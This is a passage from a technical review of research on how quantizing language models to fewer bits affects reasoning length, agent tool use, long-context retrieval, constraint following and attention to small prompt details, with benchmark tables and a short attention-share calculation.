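| 300 | 5% | 0.01% |

Lowering agreement per step from 99 to 97 percent reduces the chance that the text is still identical after 100 steps by 32 points. But a correct answer doesn't require identical text. If one disagreement in ten leads to a worse answer and the rest lead to equally good ones, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a harmful disagreement is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 percent, at 99 percent agreement, and 74 percent at 97 percent agreement. The share of harmful disagreements varies by task and cannot be determined from the agreement rate.

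The independence assumption also makes the table too pessimistic. Disagreements cluster where the original model was unsure, and at many of those points several continuations would be acceptable. An agent can also try again after an error message. But deviations can compound. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* predicts that as they accumulate, answers become more repetitive and harder to end.

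### Answers that do not end

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found this pattern, most clearly in a very small model. They tested five reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems, a programming benchmark and GPQA Diamond. They used GPTQ and AWQ to round the weights alone to 4 or 3 bits, and a third method, FlatQuant, to round weights, activations and KV cache together to 8 or 4 bits. The 8-bit versions and the 4-bit weight-only versions of the smallest model stayed close to the original in both accuracy and length. At 3 bits, accuracy fell and most models wrote more. These are averages over the five benchmarks:

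| Model | Full precision | 3-bit GPTQ | 3-bit AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5%, 11,200 tokens | 37.8%, 15,000 | 29.0%, 28,000 |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5%, 9,000 | 56.0%, 11,000 | 57.3%, 11,000 |
| Llama 8B | 61.3%, 9,600 | 49.7%, 12,700 | 46.8%, 10,100 |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7%, 8,500 | 65.5%, 8,300 | 66.7%, 9,700 |
| QwQ 32B | 79.0%, 9,900 | 72.6%, 10,300 | 72.9%, 10,500 |

The Qwen and Llama models in the table are versions that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Across all 28 combinations of model and method, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the longest answers (rank correlation −0.73). Llama 8B was an exception, losing more accuracy under AWQ than under GPTQ even though its AWQ answers were barely longer than the original's. Longer answers therefore cannot be the only way rounding reduces accuracy.

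Lotfi and colleagues sorted the 1.5-billion-weight model's wrong answers on the 500 problems of MATH-500 into four groups: overthinking, logical errors, arithmetic errors, and formatting or other faults. Overthinking means that the model reached the right answer in its working but did not give it as the final answer. The researchers labeled some of the errors by hand, then adjusted a prompt for GPT-5 until its labels matched theirs more than 95 percent of the time.

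At full precision, the model got 72 problems wrong, 19 of them (26 percent) through overthinking. Under 3-bit AWQ it got 265 wrong, and 139 of those (52 percent) were overthinking errors. Its average answer grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

The 52 percent figure, from AWQ, is the extreme case. Under 3-bit GPTQ, the same model made 39 overthinking errors out of 142, or 27 percent, so overthinking grew only in step with its other errors. Under 4-bit FlatQuant the share was 38 percent. Errors unrelated to overthinking also rose under AWQ, from 53 to 126. A model that writes four and a half times as much text will sometimes mention the right answer with no better reason to choose it than the alternatives, so in some of the 139 overthinking errors under AWQ, the model may not have worked out the answer.

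Lotfi and colleagues ran the full-precision and 3-bit AWQ models on the same text and computed the KL divergence between their predictions at every position. The tokens with the highest average divergence included "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe", which often open a new line of reasoning. Mathematical and formatting tokens had the lowest. Divergence had a correlation of 0.92 with the full-precision model's uncertainty at each position. Words that open new lines of reasoning were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions as at confident ones. When "Wait" and "So" are almost equally likely, a small error can make the model restart an argument it had finished.

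The proposed remedy needs no training. At every step, the program subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of 50 hand-picked tokens of this kind, which makes the model less likely to choose them. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, this shortened answers by 12 to 23 percent on average, depending on the size of the penalty, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect. Penalizing the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence made answers up to 41 percent longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 percent. Raising the scores of the branching words lengthened answers by up to 445 percent. These controls are good evidence that the chosen words determine the length of the answers.

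They are weaker evidence that the words explain the damage from rounding. The penalty also shortened the full-precision models' answers, by 6 to 10 percent. In the worst case, 3-bit AWQ, the penalty cut overthinking errors from 139 to 58 and raised MATH-500 accuracy from 47.0 to 61.2 percent, still far below the original model's 85.6 percent. That result uses the penalty strength that worked best for the configuration, so it somewhat overstates the benefit.

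### Harder problems and the first wrong step

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, had already tested much the same family of models, from 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They found 4-bit weights nearly lossless and 3-bit weights risky, meaning a loss of 3 percent or more. Losses were up to four times as large on harder tasks as on easy ones. The figures from Lotfi and colleagues also show larger losses on harder tasks. Under 3-bit AWQ, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score fell from 45.6 to 30.0 percent on AIME competition problems, but only from 91.1 to 90.4 percent on the school mathematics of GSM8K.

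Liu and colleagues' detailed findings on output length agree with the later study. Quantized models that lost little accuracy did not produce longer outputs, but heavy rounding could lengthen them, particularly in smaller models. The two studies appear to disagree because Liu and colleagues' abstract makes the broader claim that quantized models do not produce longer outputs.

Ordinary chat models of the same size can be more fragile. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, compared seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with their 4-bit versions. Five of them scored as follows at full precision and after 4-bit AWQ:

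| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.0 → 79.5 | 50.7 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.0 → 86.5 | 72.5 → 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.4 → 79.7 | 63.3 → 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68.2 → 61.1 | 43.7 → 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.4 → 27.1 | 24.0 → 8.0 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed each of these scores by less than 2 points. At 4 bits, Liu's 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model lost only 1.4 points on average, while the chat model of the same size in these tests lost 7 and 18 points. Perhaps long working gives a model a chance to correct its mistakes, but the studies also differ in set-up, since Li and colleagues first gave the models brief extra training to write solutions in clear steps.

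The researchers wanted solutions with clear steps so they could find the first wrong one. Five language models examined each failed solution, two people settled the disputed cases, and the automatic labels matched the final human judgment on 97.2 percent of 9,908 failures. Rounding mostly added method errors (choosing the wrong procedure or misapplying it) and execution errors (slips in calculation, mislabeled variables), while conceptual errors rose less. The first wrong step tended to come early, and the rest of the solution followed from it. Brief further training on as few as 332 examples aimed at these weaknesses restored the 4-bit models to nearly their original scores.

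Li and colleagues count overlooking a constraint, such as a boundary condition, as a conceptual error, which makes this the closest category in their scheme to missing a detail in the prompt. Conceptual errors grew less, which is mild evidence against the idea that quantization degrades attention to detail first. The evidence is only mild because the category also includes misunderstandings of theory, and because a mathematics problem is a short prompt in which nearly every element matters.

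The rise in calculation slips is compatible with Lotfi's finding that mathematical tokens change least, because the average change over thousands of tokens can stay low even when one wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

### Agents whose scores hide the damage

Rounding has many more chances to do harm in agent work, but most benchmark scores for 4-bit agents look unharmed. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. Its experiments used τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests by calling tools while another model plays the customer. They kept the customer model at full precision and ran the agent at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with 456 conversations for each combination of model, subject and precision. No 4-bit agent's score changed significantly.

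Gemma 4 31B scored 66.7 percent on telecom requests at full precision and 65.4 percent at 4 bits. In the same runs, the share of its calls that went to a tool it did not have rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent. The benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues recounted the results from their logs, allowing only two failed calls, the gap between the scores grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

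Only 0.18 percent of the 4-bit model's false calls named a tool that the original had never wrongly called, and nearly all of the false calls named real tools that belonged to the customer's side. The agent's list of tools is a specific element of its instructions, so rounding did make the model apply such an element less reliably, but only where it was already unreliable. The Qwen 3.6 models, which almost never made this mistake at full precision, did not start making it at 4 bits. Failed calls rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and subject, and in the second the rate went from 0.26 to 1.21 percent.

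*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between scores and behavior in coding agents. Four models tried 115 competition problems three times each and could run their code up to five times per problem. The 4-bit versions did not score significantly lower, though the largest model's score fell from 13.9 to 10.7 percent under AWQ, a drop close to the threshold for significance. All scores were under 14 percent, which leaves little room to detect a loss.

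Quantization had a clearer effect on how the agents solved problems. At full precision, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 Coder solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 with it (counting each attempt separately). Under AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 with it. Devstral instead tried its tool on fewer problems, 27 percent under AWQ and 21 percent under GPTQ, against 42 percent at full precision. A user who pays for every call, or whose tools can do damage, would notice these changes even though the score did not change.

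Even the direction of an effect can depend on the scoring method. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty tasks in which tools temporarily failed. For Llama 3.1 8B under one prompt, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 17.5 points higher when Hu scored each version only on the tasks it could complete without tool failures. The difference disappeared when Hu scored both versions on the same tasks. The 8-bit version led by 28.3 points over the whole process, including tasks that a version could not do at all, which is the only one of the three comparisons suited to choosing a version to deploy.

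There is also an exception to the usual view that 8 bits are safe for agents. In *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025), an 8-bit research agent took 30 seconds per step instead of 45, but it spent 55 seconds recovering from errors instead of 5 because it made more mistakes in calculation and exact output formatting. That test rounded activations as well as weights. None of Jang's 8-bit versions, which rounded only the weights, had a significant drop in performance.

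### Why some "1-bit" agents work

Below 4 bits, the evidence seems contradictory. Unsloth warns against using the 1-bit files of Qwen3.8 27B as agents, partly because the model may fail to call a tool, call it repeatedly, or return nothing unless reasoning is switched on. It recommends them only for very short factual questions. Migdał's independent tests, in which the 6.2 GB file was useless as an agent, support the warning. Yet in November 2026 Unsloth reported that 1-bit files of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 68.3 and 69.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

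Much of the contradiction comes from the "1-bit" label. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the two 1-bit files of that model take up 72.5 and 74.5 GB, against 355 GB at full precision, which works out to 3.3 and 3.4 bits per weight. The 27B model's 6.2 GB file averages 1.8 bits. The Flash-Next files are therefore closer to the 27B model's "2-bit" files, which average about 3 bits at 9.8 to 10.7 GB. The larger of those 2-bit files still worked as an agent in Migdał's tests.

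The average is high partly because Flash-Next contains a lookup table of about 51 billion weights that Unsloth never rounds below 4 bits. If the table takes 4.5 bits per weight, the rest of the smaller file averages about 2.8 bits.

The structure of the larger models also helps. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward part of each block has many alternative sets of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The experts make up most of the file, so a publisher can round them heavily and keep everything else precise without adding much to the file size. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next GGUF*, another publisher's version, keeps 8-bit weights for the one expert that every token passes through. The 27B model uses every weight for every token, so it has no large, rarely used part to round heavily.

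Top-1 agreement would not have predicted the difference. Unsloth reports about 77 percent for a 1-bit file of the 27B model, which it warns against using, and 77.3 percent for the smaller Flash-Next file. Unsloth may have tested the two models on different text, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason not to judge an agent by single-token agreement.

A quantized model can also score well despite a large loss of ability. According to Build Fast with AI, DeepSeek reported 90.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 74.2 percent on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, for an earlier release of V4.1-Flash. Unsloth reported 69.5 and 65.8 percent for its own 1-bit file. The gaps of 21 and 8 points are only approximate because the releases differ and the test set-ups may too, but the 1-bit file still seems to have lost a good deal of the model's ability.

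Better evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in which the model gets a second attempt after a failure. David Sluys, a regular contributor to the Aider community, ran most of the tests on Unsloth's files, usually about three times each. The sizes belong to the runs without reasoning:

| File label | Size | Average bits per weight | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
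|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 720 GB | about 8 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| 5-bit | 484 GB | 5.8 | 70.7% | – |
| 4-bit | 387 GB | 4.6 | 69.7% | – |
| 3-bit | 300 GB | 3.6 | 68.4% | 75.6% |
| 2-bit | 255 GB | 3.0 | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| 1-bit | 206 GB | 2.5 | 55.7% | 57.8% |

The loss is slight down to 3.6 bits and steep below 3. If errors compounded strongly over long reasoning, scores should fall faster with reasoning on than off. They do at 2 bits (a loss of 9.4 points, against 5.8 without reasoning) and at 1 bit (18.3 against 15.9), but at 3 bits the model lost less with reasoning on. With 225 exercises, differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. A Hugging Face user, Fernanda24 (2025), found much the same result at 4 bits with another model, reporting a gap of two exercises between a 4-bit Qwen3 Coder 480B and the original.

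It also matters which tensors get the extra bits. Unsloth reports that storing one set of attention-key tensors at 8 bits instead of 4 added only about 100 MB to the DeepSeek file but sharply raised its accuracy. Several other publishers' 1-bit and 2-bit files of the same model failed to load or produced nonsense and endless loops. Some of those failures came from a bug in the chat template rather than from the rounding, and Unsloth used its corrected template for any of those files that would not run.

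## Evidence on small details in prompts

Quantized agents fail for many reasons besides missing a detail in the prompt, so testing whether quantization makes a model overlook small things requires tasks whose answer depends on one easily missed element. These tasks fall into five kinds, and researchers have studied some far more than others. The last column of the table lists the precisions at which researchers have tested an original model and its quantized versions on the same prompts.

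| Kind of task | Example | Bits per weight tested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | Return a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text | 8 and 4, and 3 for models from 2023 |
| Noticing that a fact is absent | Answer "none" when the text lacks the requested number | 8 and 4, but in a score that also counts finding facts |
| Telling apart two nearly identical claims | Decide which of two statements about a novel is true | 8 and 4, with the original models close to guessing |
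| Obeying many constraints at once | Write a story that meets 39 conditions | 8 down to 2 |
| Noticing an altered version of a familiar puzzle | Solve a river-crossing puzzle in which only the goat has to cross | none |

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025), from a team based mainly at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, covers every kind except altered puzzles. The team tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. They compared each model with five quantized versions: FP8 (which also rounds activations to 8 bits), GPTQ at 8 and 4 bits, AWQ at 4 bits, and NF4. They mostly used published files and standard recipes, so the results describe what people download rather than the best each method can do. The five benchmarks contain about 9,700 examples in total.

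| Benchmark | Task | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| RULER | Find values hidden in English text | 900 |
| ONERULER | Find one hidden value, or report that there is none, in 26 languages | 7,800 |
| NoCha | Judge pairs of nearly identical claims about a book | 723 pairs |
| CS4 | Write a story that meets 9, 23 or 39 constraints | 150 |
| FActScore | Write a factual biography | 100 |

Averaged across all models and tasks, the 8-bit versions lost less than 1 point, AWQ lost 1.8, 4-bit GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. The losses varied widely by task.

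### Finding a stated fact

RULER is a needle test that scatters key-value pairs through a long text. The model must return the value for one key, while the other pairs act as distractors. In a harder version the values are random 32-character strings, and in another the model must list every value that shares a key. Mekala and colleagues ran each version with 8,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens of text.

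At 8,000 tokens, models quantized with any of the five methods scored about as well as the originals. The 4-bit versions did worse on longer texts, losing an average of up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens. For 64,000 and 128,000 tokens combined, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.7 points with NF4, Qwen 2.5 7B lost 29.7 and Qwen 2.5 32B lost 15.7. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.2 points and Qwen 2.5 72B lost 10.3. All other losses with these two methods were between 3 and 10 points. At 8 bits, only the FP8 version of Qwen 2.5 32B lost 3 points or more.

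This supports the hypothesis only for very long texts. A 4-bit model could still find one value in a text of 8,000 tokens, which is about 6,000 English words. Harder retrieval did not reliably lead to larger losses. For three of the five methods, the task that RULER's designers consider easiest was not the least affected.

Kurtic and colleagues had earlier run RULER on Llama 3.1 and reported negligible losses. Mekala and colleagues point out that this result averages over tasks and text lengths, including short texts, and that the earlier study tested only one 4-bit method, GPTQ.

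Li, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models*, tested retrieval of key-value pairs in texts of up to 16,000 tokens and questions about several documents in texts of up to 6,000. With weights rounded to 3 bits, Mixtral 8x7B and Vicuna 7B lost noticeably more accuracy on texts above 4,000 tokens than on shorter ones. At 4 bits, most models stayed within 2 percent of the original at either length. This is the closest to a controlled needle-in-a-haystack test on 3-bit weights, but both models date from 2023 and the main results use plain rounding.

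Another 2024 study varied the number of documents in the prompt. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared six models of 7 or 8 billion weights with their 4-bit AWQ versions. In one task, the model had to predict a user's rating of a product from the user's earlier reviews. This table shows how much larger the prediction error became after quantization, with negative numbers for a smaller error:

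| Model | No earlier reviews | Five reviews | As many as fit in 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | −2.9% | 23.3% | 80.2% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.9% | 13.0% | 23.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5% | 8.1% | 14.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 7.8% | −1.8% | −1.8% |

Rounding hurt three of these models more as the prompt grew, but this did not happen with OpenChat, the best of the six at the task. Yazan and colleagues conclude that a model that does a task well at full precision keeps most of its long-text ability at 4 bits. However, the task measures how well a model picks up a reviewer's general habits from many examples, so a model could overlook a single review and still predict well.

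Later work confirms that needle scores at 4 bits depend heavily on the quantization method. *CAGE* (2025), which proposes a quantization-aware training method, reports an average RULER score of 88.3 for the full-precision Llama 3.1 8B. The score fell to 65.1 with 4-bit GPTQ and 41.5 with plain rounding, while two forms of quantization-aware training reached 68.7 and 73.2. The 4-bit versions had also received extra instruction training, which the full-precision base model apparently had not, so quantization may not account for the whole drop.

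Performance on long texts seems to hold up at higher precision. In *TileQuant*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept some blocks of Llama 3.2 3B's weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 8. They report that this preserved quality on long-context tasks, including retrieving a line from texts of up to about 43,000 tokens. With a fifth of the blocks at 16 bits, the model beat the original in 26 of 27 combinations of dataset and text length on a long-text question-answering test.

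There appears to be no published needle test of a recent model with 2-bit or 3-bit weights. The nearest substitute measures how well such models predict very long texts. *StrataFlux* (2026) compares quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B with the original on 128,000-token stretches of old books, keeping the KV cache at 16 bits so that only the weights differ. KL divergence was 0.016 at 4 bits, 0.057 at 3 bits and 0.473 at 2 bits. Perplexity rose from 10.32 to 10.87 at 3 bits and to 15.89 at 2 bits. The 2-bit model's predictions changed a great deal, but an average over all tokens cannot show whether the model would still find a particular fact.

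Long agent tasks provide indirect evidence against an early loss of detail. The median context in DeepSWE is 92,000 tokens, and an agent that lost track of facts in that much text would probably do badly. In *NariQ*, Kim (2026) ran Qwen3.8 27B once on each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The original model solved 44, a 3.0-bit version 47, a 2.5-bit version 46 and a 2.0-bit version 33. Kim had used recordings of the original model working as an agent to choose which weights to protect.

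Files made in other ways did much worse. In Unsloth's published results, no file at or below 3 bits solved more than 72 percent as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. One 3-bit file solved only 63 percent as many but came within a point of the original on AIME, whose problems are short. That gap is consistent with heavy rounding harming long-context work first. But a DeepSWE task also takes an agent about 150 tool calls on average, so a lower score does not mean that the model overlooked something in its context.

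Most needle scores at 2 bits come from tests of the KV cache. In *D-Quant* (2026), an older method that stores the cache at 2.25 bits per value lowered Qwen3 8B's RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 72.1 to 33.8. The paper's own method, at almost the same size, averaged 86.5 over all lengths, compared with 87.3 for the original. In *Faithfulness Is Not Free*, Asad, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rounded stored caches of retrieved documents to 4 bits for Qwen2.5 7B. Among answers that stayed correct but changed in how well the documents supported them, over 90 percent became less well supported. Neither result shows what rounding the weights would do.

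A model can also get a perfect needle score despite large changes in its attention output. *HiFA4* (2026) tests 4-bit arithmetic inside the attention step of Qwen3 8B, again without testing weight rounding. The simplest version changed the output of attention by 51.5 percent at 4,000 tokens and by 63.1 percent at 40,000, yet it found the needle every time, as the original did. A model can evidently still find a single conspicuous fact after a large disturbance, so a needle test needs distractors or longer texts to detect moderate damage.

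### Noticing that a fact is absent

ONERULER has two kinds of prompt. In one, the text contains a single value to find and no distractors. In the other, it contains four distractors but not the requested value, so the model must answer that there is none.

The largest loss in the UMass study comes from this benchmark. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens combined, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points under NF4, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6 points. (The paper's appendix gives the Llama loss as 66 points.) The effect of the same 4-bit format on a task can therefore differ greatly between large models.

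It is less clear what the Llama version had stopped doing, because the published scores appear to combine both kinds of prompt. If the two kinds count equally, a model that always answered "none" would score 50 percent. Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points, so it scored at most 41 percent, and answering "none" too readily cannot explain the whole loss.

The model had also kept its ability to find facts in long English texts, since NF4 lowered its RULER scores by no more than 10 points. Language may be part of the explanation. Averaged over the five models, NF4 lowered ONERULER scores by 14 points in widely used languages other than English, whereas no 4-bit method lowered them by more than 4.6 points in English. A fault specific to this model's NF4 version could also be responsible.

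The combined score can hide losses too. Of the five quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the NF4 one did best on ONERULER, although it had lost 30.7 points on RULER. One possible reason is that a damaged model answers "none" more often, which loses points when the value is present and gains points when it is absent. Llama 3.1 70B did become more reluctant to answer when asked to write biographies, giving no checkable facts in 29 percent of cases at full precision and 52 percent under NF4. Without separate scores for prompts with and without the value, it is unclear whether quantization makes models worse at noticing that something is missing.

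### Telling apart two nearly identical claims

NoCha comes closest to testing the hypothesis as people usually state it. Each item pairs a true claim about a book with a false one that differs in one small but important respect. The UMass team used 723 pairs about 46 novels and three story collections, each short enough to fit in 128,000 tokens. The model reads the whole book, judges each claim separately, and gets credit only if it labels both correctly.

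Guessing would get 25 percent of the claim pairs in NoCha right, and the five models averaged about 30 percent at full precision. Quantized versions that only guessed would therefore score only about 5 points lower on average. The small average losses on NoCha do not show that 4-bit models can still tell the claims apart, because the original models barely could.

Scores can also fall below 25 percent for reasons unrelated to detail. All the models answered "false" more often than "true", and a model that answered "false" to every claim would get no pairs right. AWQ strengthened this tendency, so a drop in the score may reflect a stronger bias toward one answer.

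Some of the larger models lost more than the average suggests. On books above 75,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 72B lost 14 points under 4-bit GPTQ and 12 under AWQ, and Llama 3.1 70B lost 13 points under 8-bit GPTQ. That 8-bit version had done well on both needle tests, so quantization may impair fine distinctions before it impairs simple retrieval. But it was also unusual, because the standard recipe had damaged the model and the team had to make its own version with an extra step. On shorter books the effects followed no pattern, and four of the five quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than the original.

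### Obeying many constraints at once

In CS4, the model writes a short story that must satisfy a list of constraints. One prompt in the paper asks for a story set in a Starbucks in Chicago a week before Christmas, in which the main character is introverted, communicates by text message and leaves a meeting early. GPT-4o checks each story against the list, three constraints at a time. For stories with 39 constraints, its verdicts matched a human reader's on about 37 when given three at a time, but on 32 when given all of them at once.

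Two of the three 4-bit methods left the models' ability to satisfy constraints in prompts intact. Compared with the original models, the share of constraints satisfied rose by 0.3 points with AWQ and by 0.8 with 4-bit GPTQ. It fell by 0.3 points with 8-bit GPTQ, by 1.0 with NF4 and by 1.8 with FP8. Only the NF4 and FP8 losses were statistically significant, and both grew with the number of constraints. FP8 uses twice as many bits per weight as AWQ but did worse, so the number of bits cannot explain how the methods ranked. Unlike the other four methods, FP8 also rounds activations.

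Meanwhile, the stories' coherence scores fell by an average of 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B, excluding FP8, and 6.8 points for Qwen 2.5 7B. In these smaller models, overall quality declined before attention to listed requirements did, the reverse of the hypothesized order. This evidence is limited because the constraints were details such as a setting or a character trait, which are harder to overlook than a single exception in a page of text.

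IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, also shows no steady decline at moderate precision. Kurt ran it on llama.cpp files of Llama 3.1 8B:

| File | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Q3_K_L | 79.1 |
| Q4_K_S | 80.3 |
| Q5_0 | 80.1 |
| Q6_K | 77.6 |
| Q8_0 | 78.8 |

None of these files is aggressively quantized, since even Q3_K_L averages more than 4 bits per weight. In Migdał's tests for Quesma, Qwen3.8 27B's score on IFBench, a similar benchmark, stayed level down to about 3 bits.

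At 2 bits, the results depend on the model and the method. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored 28.3 on IFEval at full precision, 24.4 after 2-bit rounding with the YAQA method, and 15.3 with the VPTQ method, even though the VPTQ version used more than 2 bits per weight. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, lost a meaningful part of its ability with YAQA, and later adjustments restored it only when the test used the model's chat template.

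The paper concludes that "instruction following is not a casualty of the 2-bit transition". Its figures support this only for some combinations of model and method. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 86 percent of its score with YAQA but only 54 percent with VPTQ. Another weakness is that the model failed on more than 70 percent of the prompts even at full precision.

Models can also overlook conditions in mathematics problems. Li, Ning and colleagues quantized LLaMA2 70B to 3 bits and sorted the resulting errors into faulty logic, calculation errors, copying mistakes and missed conditions. Faulty logic made up about half of the errors and calculation errors about a fifth. Missed conditions, the category closest to overlooking a detail, were less common than either.

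### Noticing an altered version of a familiar puzzle

Some tests alter a well-known riddle so that its usual answer no longer applies. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), the best-known collection, makes slight changes to familiar riddles, paradoxes and thought experiments. In the usual river-crossing puzzle, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across in several trips. In one altered version, only the goat has to get across, so one trip is enough. A model that overlooks the change gives the usual multi-trip solution.

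No published run appears to compare several precisions of one model on *Misguided Attention* or a similar set. Claims that quantization makes models fall for altered riddles therefore rest on anecdotes, and they are hard to assess because full-precision models fail so often. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) measured accuracy on riddles that need an inventive answer and on altered versions with the trick removed:

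| Model | Riddles with a trick | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% |

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found a similar pattern in 11 models, with the best nearly perfect on familiar puzzles but much worse on altered ones. If a 4-bit Llama 3.3 70B fails one altered riddle, the unquantized model would have failed it about half the time too.

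It is also unclear whether rounding should raise or lower these scores. A model gives the famous answer when its memory of the riddle outweighs the changed words in the prompt. Rounding could weaken its response to the changed words, but it could also weaken the memory. Finding out would require comparing scores on many riddles at several precisions.

### One lost detail in one run

A typical anecdote comes from the discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page on Hugging Face. A user asked two versions of Kimi K3, a large open model, to build an animation of a glass aquarium that cracks and bursts. One version ran on the service of Moonshot, the model's developer, and the other, Unsloth's UD-Q2_K_XL file, ran on a rented machine. The prompt had dozens of requirements, including transparent glass, a crack that spreads before the burst, at least 30 shards, and damage to only one side panel.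 Another user remarked that "the Q2 made the glass go away".

The 2-bit version seems to have left out glass that the prompt explicitly asked for, as the hypothesis predicts, but the user posted only one result from each version. If both versions left out the glass in one run out of five, a single pair of runs would show it missing only from the quantized version 16 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.8). The versions also ran on different services, so the engine and settings may have differed along with the weights. The remark is also ambiguous, because transparent glass can be present in the code but invisible on the screen.

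A model that meets each of 40 requirements in a long prompt 98 percent of the time will miss at least one in 55 percent of its runs. Someone who compares two outputs will therefore usually find a detail missing from one of them, and will tend to blame quantization if the detail is missing from the quantized model's output. Another user in the same discussion asked everyone who posts comparisons to run each model several times.

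Unsloth's Flappy Bird test of DeepSeek R1 shows how much the missing details can vary between runs of the same file. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-R1 Dynamic 1.58-bit* page lists the score for each requirement and each random seed, the number that determines which tokens the program draws. Two runs of the smallest file scored as follows on the requirements where they differed:

| Requirement | First run | Second run |
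|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.5 | 1 |
| Acceleration with the space bar | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shape of the bird | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total for all ten requirements | 7 | 7.25 |

The total hardly changed between the two runs, and in both the program failed to start because of a coding error. However, the first run alone might lead a reader to conclude that rounding to 1.58 bits made the model handle the background and the bird less accurately, while the second would suggest a problem with the controls.

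The visible effects of quantization can be small when testers collect enough samples. Migdał asked quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B to draw pelicans on bicycles, and rounding did not affect the drawings at 4 bits or more. The 3-bit versions and some of the 2-bit versions drew slightly worse pictures, but the difference showed only in averages over many drawings.

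## Why small details may be lost first

Tests of small details have given mixed results, but there is a plausible reason to expect quantization to affect such details early. Rounding the weights disturbs every score a model computes, but it changes the outcome only where the highest-scoring option was narrowly ahead. If a model picks up easily overlooked details by narrow margins, rounding should affect them before it affects anything obvious. There is good evidence that narrow leads are easily overturned, but much less that small prompt details depend on them, and one direct test of the idea inside the attention step did not support it.

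### Narrow wins

Suppose rounding changes each score by at most ε. In the worst case, the highest score falls by ε while a lower one rises by ε, so their order can reverse only if the gap was less than 2ε. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.76 can switch order if ε is 0.03, but not if it is 0.01. If rounding lowers both scores equally, their order stays the same. Felicio's rule for output probabilities has the same form.

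Attention has no single winner, since softmax gives every earlier token a share, but a similar argument applies. If one key leads n distractors by g, and the distractors all have the same score, its share of attention is

share = 1 / (1 + n × e^(−g))

Suppose a key scores 12 and its distractors each score 5, so g is 7, and rounding lowers the key's score by 1.

| Distractors | Share before | Share after |
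|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 29% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% | 0.4% |

With 10 distractors, the key is so far ahead that the loss has little effect, but with 1,000 it loses almost half its attention. A key needs a lead of ln n over n distractors to get half of the attention, which is 2.3 for 10 distractors, 6.9 for 1,000 and 11.5 for 100,000. This would explain why the 4-bit models in the UMass study could find a value in 8,000 tokens but often missed it in 128,000.

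Rounding error can reduce attention to the right key even if it changes only the distractors' scores. If rounding shifts each distractor's score at random, with a standard deviation of 1, the sum of their exponentials rises on average by a factor of about 1.65, because the exponential turns an upward shift into a larger change than an equal downward one. The right key's share of attention then falls from 52 to 40 percent among 1,000 distractors, but only from 99.1 to 98.5 percent among 10.

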